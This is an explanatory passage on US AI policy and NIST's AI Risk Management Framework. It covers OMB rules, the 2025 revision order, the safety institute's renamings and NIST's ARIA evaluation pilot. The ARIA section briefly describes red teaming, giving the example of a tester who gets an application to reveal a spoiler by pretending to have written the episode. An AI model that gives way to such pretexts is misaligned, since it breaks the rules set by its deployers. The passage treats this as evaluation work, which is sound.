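The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its March 2024 memorandum M-24-10 required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to apply minimum practices to any AI that could affect people's safety or rights. These included assessing each system's impact, testing it in realistic conditions and monitoring it after launch. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not comply by 1 December 2024 unless they obtained an extension or waiver. OMB encouraged but did not require agencies to adopt further practices from the AI RMF.

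In April 2025 OMB replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, which has a single category of "high-impact" AI and gave agencies a year to put its minimum practices in place. These practices still include testing before launch, impact assessments and monitoring. M-25-21 lists them in full, so an agency can comply without consulting the AI RMF. They still show NIST's influence, because Executive Order 14110 had told OMB to derive the original practices partly from the AI RMF. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI.

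Members of Congress tried to require federal agencies to use the AI RMF. Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act in November 2023, and a House version followed in January 2024. The bills would also have extended the framework to agencies' suppliers through procurement. Neither passed before that Congress ended in January 2025.

The Department of Homeland Security came closer to making the framework binding on private companies. In April 2024 it published safety and security guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The guidelines use the four functions of the AI RMF and address three kinds of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the systems' design or implementation. Executive Order 14110 had required the agencies that oversee these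 industries to take steps towards making the guidelines, or parts of them, mandatory. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed that requirement but did not itself withdraw the guidelines.

The State Department's July 2024 profile on AI and human rights uses the same four functions to help governments, companies and civil society respect international human rights when they build or use AI. Anyone can still use it, but the department has moved it to its archive of web pages from the Biden administration, which suggests that it no longer reflects current policy.

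In November 2026, the federal regulator of national banks introduced a framework for examiners that does not adopt the AI RMF's four functions, though it covers some of the same topics, including testing, documentation and human oversight. It has sixteen components under six headings, from purpose to assurance, and supplements the risk management that banks already do. It suggests stronger controls where failure would do more damage, so a simple program that can start payments may need stronger controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Banks do not have to set a separate risk appetite for AI.

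### Companies' claims and outside checks

Most evidence about how companies use the framework comes from the companies themselves. In a contribution to the AIRC's use-case page, Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, described how it had compared its own responsible-AI practices with the framework's outcomes. Such accounts can help other firms see where to start, but NIST does not check them.

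Workday later paid for outside checks. In June 2025 it announced that Coalfire, a security assessment firm, had attested to its alignment with the AI RMF, and that another firm, Schellman, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. NIST runs no certification scheme for the AI RMF, so an assessor has to decide how to turn the framework's flexible outcomes into pass-or-fail criteria. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, sets requirements, and a certifier normally returns each year to check that the organisation still meets them.

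Both kinds of check mainly cover how a company manages AI and do not establish that a particular product is accurate or fair. In May 2025, a month before Workday's announcement, a federal judge in California allowed age discrimination claims over the company's applicant-screening tools to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday denies the claims, and the ruling did not decide whether they were true. Deciding that would require evidence about the tools' results, which a certificate for a management system does not provide.

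Surveys offer more evidence about AI governance in general than about use of the AI RMF. When the International Association of Privacy Professionals surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories for a 2025 report, 77% said their organisations were working on AI governance. The share is probably lower among ordinary businesses, since people who work in privacy and governance are more likely to answer such a survey. "Working on governance" could also mean anything from drafting a policy to running a full testing programme. A useful survey of AI RMF adoption would ask which subcategories an organisation has put into practice, for which systems, and whether anyone outside the organisation has checked this.

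### Whether voluntary guidance changes enough

Critics argue that guidance without duties, audits or penalties changes little. They say companies that are already careful will follow it, but those most likely to cause harm can ignore it or adopt its vocabulary without changing what they do. EPIC is among the critics who want legislation.

One reply to criticism of NIST is that it has no power to make its guidance mandatory, but this does not address the complaint that the United States relies too heavily on voluntary guidance.

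Flexible guidance can spread quickly. NIST published version 1.0 of the framework about two years after Congress asked for it, and companies could use it the same day. Colorado passed its first AI law in May 2024, but by December 2026 it had applied neither that law nor its replacement. A hospital, a bank and a city council can also use the same framework without waiting for rules written for each of them.

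The flexibility that helps guidance spread also makes it hard to enforce. NIST tells organisations to choose the outcomes that suit them, so a court cannot easily decide whether a company has complied. Texas relied on the word "substantially" to set the standard, and Colorado relied on "reasonable". Shook, Hardy & Bacon says Colorado's new law simplifies compliance partly by removing vague standards. It is much easier to check whether a company sent an explanation within 30 days than whether its risk programme was reasonable. However, a company can meet the deadline and still use a tool that nobody tested properly, so such specific duties don't replace risk management.

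Contracts may be the most practical way to make the framework's practices enforceable, because they need no new law. The retailer could require its model supplier to share test results, give notice before changing the model and report serious failures within a day. If the supplier broke those promises, the retailer could sue or leave. This works best for large customers, because a small shop will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 can help smaller buyers, who can ask for a certificate even if they cannot negotiate or carry out an audit.

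It is still unknown whether any of this reduces harm. There seems to be no published study comparing harm from similar AI systems at organisations that do and do not use the AI RMF. The evaluation of effectiveness that NIST promised in 2023 would be the obvious place to start. Such a comparison would be difficult because careful companies are more likely to adopt the framework and might have fewer accidents anyway. Companies that adopt it may also look harder for failures and record more of them, so their figures could get worse even as their systems got safer. Researchers could reduce both problems by having outsiders run the same tests on comparable systems before and after adoption.

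## The 2025 order to revise the framework and what followed

On 23 July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the AI RMF. The Trump administration had already revoked the executive order behind much of NIST's recent AI work and given the agency's AI safety institute a new name and mission. In early December 2026 there was still no sign of a published draft of the revised framework, and version 1.0 remained the current text.

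### The safety institute and its successors

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave NIST 270 days to complete several tasks, and NIST released the results together on the deadline, 26 July 2024. They included the Generative AI Profile, guidance on secure software development for generative AI, and a plan for American involvement in global AI standards. NIST also released Dioptra, free software for testing how attacks affect a model's performance, and AI 800-1, a draft on how developers of powerful general-purpose models can limit their misuse.

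The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to carry out part of this programme, especially testing the most capable models. More than 200 companies, universities and civil-society groups joined the institute's consortium at its launch in February 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

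President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. NIST's publications stayed online, but agencies no longer had instructions to continue the work. On 23 January, Trump called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and ordered an action plan within 180 days. In March, Wired reported that in a new agreement for consortium members, NIST had dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it was looking for and had asked members to prioritize reducing ideological bias.

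In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), arguing that national security had served for too long as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the testing for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, so the institute's technical work changed less than its stated mission. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas as spreading the use of AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

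The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Bringing model evaluators closer to AI policymakers could speed up decisions, but it could also make it harder to show that the evaluations are independent. The center was still publishing through NIST on 24 November, when it requested comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example in planning a cyberattack.

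### Which passages the instruction affects

The AI Action Plan's instruction to revise the AI RMF is one sentence in a part about free speech. The White House did not list the passages it wanted changed. Of the topics it wanted removed, only DEI appears by name in the Core.

| Subject | Core of version 1.0 | Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | No mention | Part of "information integrity", one of the twelve risks |
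| DEI | In the title of Govern 3; Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 also mention demographic diversity | Suggested action under Map 1.2 to include a range of demographic groups in risk teams |
| Climate change | No mention, but Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact and sustainability | Environmental impact is one of the twelve risks, with an estimate of carbon emissions from training a model |

On a narrow reading of the order, NIST could comply by editing a few lines. Under Govern 3.1, a diverse team informs decisions about risk, and NIST lists demographics as one kind of diversity, alongside disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds. If NIST deleted "demographics", Govern 3.1 would still make sense. Map 1.2 would still call for people from several disciplines with knowledge of the system's users. Govern 3.2 comes under the same title as Govern 3.1, but it covers the roles of people who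 work with or oversee AI and doesn't concern workforce diversity.

A broad reading, treating fairness as DEI and environmental impact as climate change, would go much further. Measure 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias, and Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, are the two subcategories that could lose their whole purpose. "Fair, with harmful bias managed" is also one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and NIST explains fairness partly in terms of equity. In the executive summary, NIST warns of "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" and names the environment and the planet among the things that AI can harm.

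The retailer's chatbot is an example of what would be lost if Measure 2.11 were removed. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 test questions came from fluent writers and 200 from people writing in a second language. If the bot gave 4 wrong answers to the fluent writers and 8 to the second-language writers, its overall error rate would be 1.2%, within the retailer's 2% tolerance. But the rate for second-language writers would be 4%. The retailer would find this out only by comparing the two groups, whether or not it called the comparison a fairness test.

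It is also unclear whether the instruction covers the Generative AI Profile. The White House named only the AI RMF, but the profile's full title begins with the framework's name, and the profile contains most of the material on misinformation. Removing that material need not affect tests for confabulation, such as the retailer's bot inventing a refund policy, because NIST treats confabulation as a separate risk.

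NIST's standards plan, AI 100-5, offers a limited precedent. Executive Order 14110 had called for the 2024 edition, so the plan lost its legal basis when the order was revoked. NIST still issued a 2025 edition after the change of government, and describes it on the AIRC as a plan to promote AI standards based on NIST's own risk management principles. That makes wholesale withdrawal of the AI RMF less likely, though nobody had told NIST to remove particular subjects from the standards plan.

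### The case for the change and the case against

The administration bases its case on free speech and accuracy. Trump signed an order on censorship on his first day back in office, accusing the Biden administration of using the fight against misinformation to suppress constitutionally protected speech. The White House wrote in the AI Action Plan that AI bought by the government should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". A companion order cited an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders, because its developers had put DEI requirements ahead of accuracy. The White House also promised to reject "radical climate dogma", which it associates with obstacles to building data centres and power plants.

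Voluntary guidance can have legal effects, as the Texas law shows, so the worry about speech has some basis. A company that wants credit for following NIST's guidance might restrict lawful opinions to be safe, especially if it has to decide for itself what counts as misinformation.

Critics reply that the administration is itself using government power to shape what AI systems can say. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the government should not make models follow its version of the truth. A researcher who worked with the safety institute, speaking anonymously to Wired about the consortium agreement, said to expect AI that is unfair, discriminatory, unsafe and deployed irresponsibly. Critics also see bias as a product fault that engineers need to measure like any other.

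NIST's own tests support their last point. In 2019 it evaluated 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers and found that many of them were more likely to wrongly match photographs of two different people when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white, often by a factor of ten to a hundred. A police force or bank needs to know this before it buys such a system, regardless of its views on diversity programmes.

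The case for revision is therefore stronger for some passages than for others. Whether a government agency should recommend demographic diversity in a company's risk team is a political question on which reasonable people disagree, and version 1.0 doesn't measure how much difference such diversity makes. Removing the comparison of error rates between groups would make it harder for organisations using the guidance to find failures. The case for revising the environmental passages falls between these two. An organisation can manage a model's accuracy without estimating its energy use, but the estimate is useful to anyone who pays for electricity or has to supply it.

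The process behind the change is also open to objection. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes how version 1.0 was developed as consensus-driven, open and transparent. The White House decided part of the revision before NIST had consulted anyone. Elected governments are entitled to direct their agencies, but companies and foreign standards bodies have used the AI RMF partly because it looked like the product of technical consultation. A public draft with reasons for each deletion would help NIST keep that reputation.

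### A revision in progress and a new name for AI

NIST has said in its notices only that the revision is in progress and that an updated Playbook will follow. Progress has been slow by the agency's standards, since it wrote all of version 1.0 in about eighteen months.

The site's wording has changed faster. By September 2026 the front page called the center the "NIST AI Resource Center", without "Trustworthy and Responsible", and described its resources as help with TEVV, the testing and checking of AI systems. The About page still used the original name. The shorter name may not reflect a change in aims, since NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which leads work on the framework, still describes its aim as trustworthy technology, though it too puts TEVV first.

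On 29 September Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order applies to websites, reports, correspondence and other documents that are not statutes. The order defines the new term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Under this definition a retailer's chatbot is "super intelligence", although researchers and AI companies normally reserve the term for systems that surpass the best human minds in almost every field.

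The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*). The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). California's governor instead told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". A company that works with both governments may need to explain in its policies that "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" mean the same thing.

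NIST responded within a day. On 30 September it updated its topic page on AI, now called *Super intelligence*, but the menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". On the AIRC's Metrology Center page, NIST now also mixes the terms, calling the site the "SI Resource Center (AIRC)" and referring to the characteristics in the "NIST AI RMF". The site has three names, counting those on the front page and the About page.

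The change can affect a publication's number as well as its wording. NIST numbered the November draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) SP 2400-102 and called its predecessors the "historical NIST AI 100-2 series". Revised versions of the AI RMF (NIST AI 100-1) and the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) could also get new numbers and titles.

### What NIST has published in the meantime

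While the revision of the main framework is pending, NIST has published related guidance, much of it on security and testing. On 16 December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft covers protecting AI systems from attack, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attackers who use AI. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains that the profile adds AI priorities to the existing framework without replacing any of it. The law firm predicts that regulators and plaintiffs could treat the profile as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and National Law Review says an initial public draft was to follow.

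In a companion project, NIST is preparing more specific instructions for AI, called overlays. They draw on SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, such as limits on who can access a system. Each overlay selects and adapts the controls for one kind of system, and the planned set covers uses such as generative AI assistants and software agents. For the retailer, an overlay could specify which controls should protect the store of approved documents from tampering, which the AI RMF does not do.

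On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a new AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure, intended to help operators choose risk management practices for AI. This is the clearest evidence that NIST expects to keep the framework after revising it. But if NIST changes or renumbers outcomes in the Core, it will have to rework any profile it has written against version 1.0.

The "zero drafts" pilot is meant to speed up the writing of formal standards. NIST writes a first draft with public input, then offers it to a standards body, whose members can change it through their usual process. This lets small firms and researchers contribute without sitting on a committee for years. In July 2026 NIST released a draft with guidance and templates for the documentation that AI developers publish, and took comments until 16 September. A second proposed standard would cover testing, evaluation, verification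 and validation (TEVV). NIST's *Outline* of it includes specific testing methods only in an appendix, because they vary so much and some are immature. The standard would give organisations a common way to plan and describe their tests, but they would still have to find suitable ones.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft announced on 7 August, deals with that choice. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the framework sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives instead of using one standard test. The AI Technology Evaluation, which Kelley reported in July, complements this approach with tests that NIST runs itself. Its exclusive data matters because a model that has seen the test questions in training can score well without being able to do the task.

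NIST has also worked on how to respond to AI incidents, which include attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. More than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject in May 2026. The AI Action Plan prompted this work too. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) identifies a need to update NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to clarify who is responsible for what. For instance, if the retailer's bot began promising false refunds after the supplier changed its model, the retailer would see the complaints but only the supplier could inspect the change.

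### The ARIA pilot

NIST's most ambitious recent evaluations began before the change of government. Its *AI measurement and evaluation* page lists two programmes from 2024. In the GenAI Challenge, some teams build systems that generate content and others try to tell that content apart from human work. Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) examines what happens when people use an AI system, which is closer to the AI RMF's emphasis on context. Reva Schwartz, who had worked on the framework and the Playbook, led ARIA at its launch.

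For the pilot, ARIA 0.1, outside teams submitted applications based on language models, and NIST set three scenarios. In "TV Spoilers", an application had to discuss television programmes without revealing protected plot details. In "Meal Planner", it had to adapt its suggestions to people's dietary needs, and in "Pathfinder" it had to give accurate information about places and travel. These tasks are harmless but stand in for serious ones, since a system that reveals protected plot details might also reveal medical records.

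NIST designed three levels of testing:

- Model testing checks, with prepared prompts, whether the application can do what its developer claims.
- Red teaming has people deliberately try to make the application break its rules.
- Field testing has people use the application as ordinary users would.

The levels can produce different results. An application might refuse every direct request for a spoiler in model testing, then reveal the ending to a red teamer who pretends to have written the episode. Field testing would help show whether ordinary users encounter the same problem.

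Expert annotators then judged the conversations, and the testers answered questions about their experience. NIST combined these data in a measurement tool called the Contextual Robustness Index. The index is structured as a tree, with individual judgements as the lowest branches and each higher level summarising the ones below. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 10 is the worst, an application that scored 1 in model testing, 7 in red teaming and 1 in field testing would average 3, the same as an application that scored 3 at every level. The tree keeps the separate scores visible, so a buyer who expects hostile users can see that the first application is riskier.

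NIST's main finding was that this method is feasible. That is useful progress in measuring qualities that can't be reduced to a single number, such as safety and fairness. The finding doesn't establish that a low score predicts less harm after launch. Showing that would require following the same applications in real use.

The approach also depends on human judgement. Annotators may disagree about whether a vague hint counts as a spoiler, and the tree's designer has to decide how much weight to give each branch. Volunteers who ask for a meal plan in a test have less at stake than someone with an allergy who will eat the meal. Human testing is also expensive to repeat, and developers now update models so often that an application could change before NIST finishes analysing the results.
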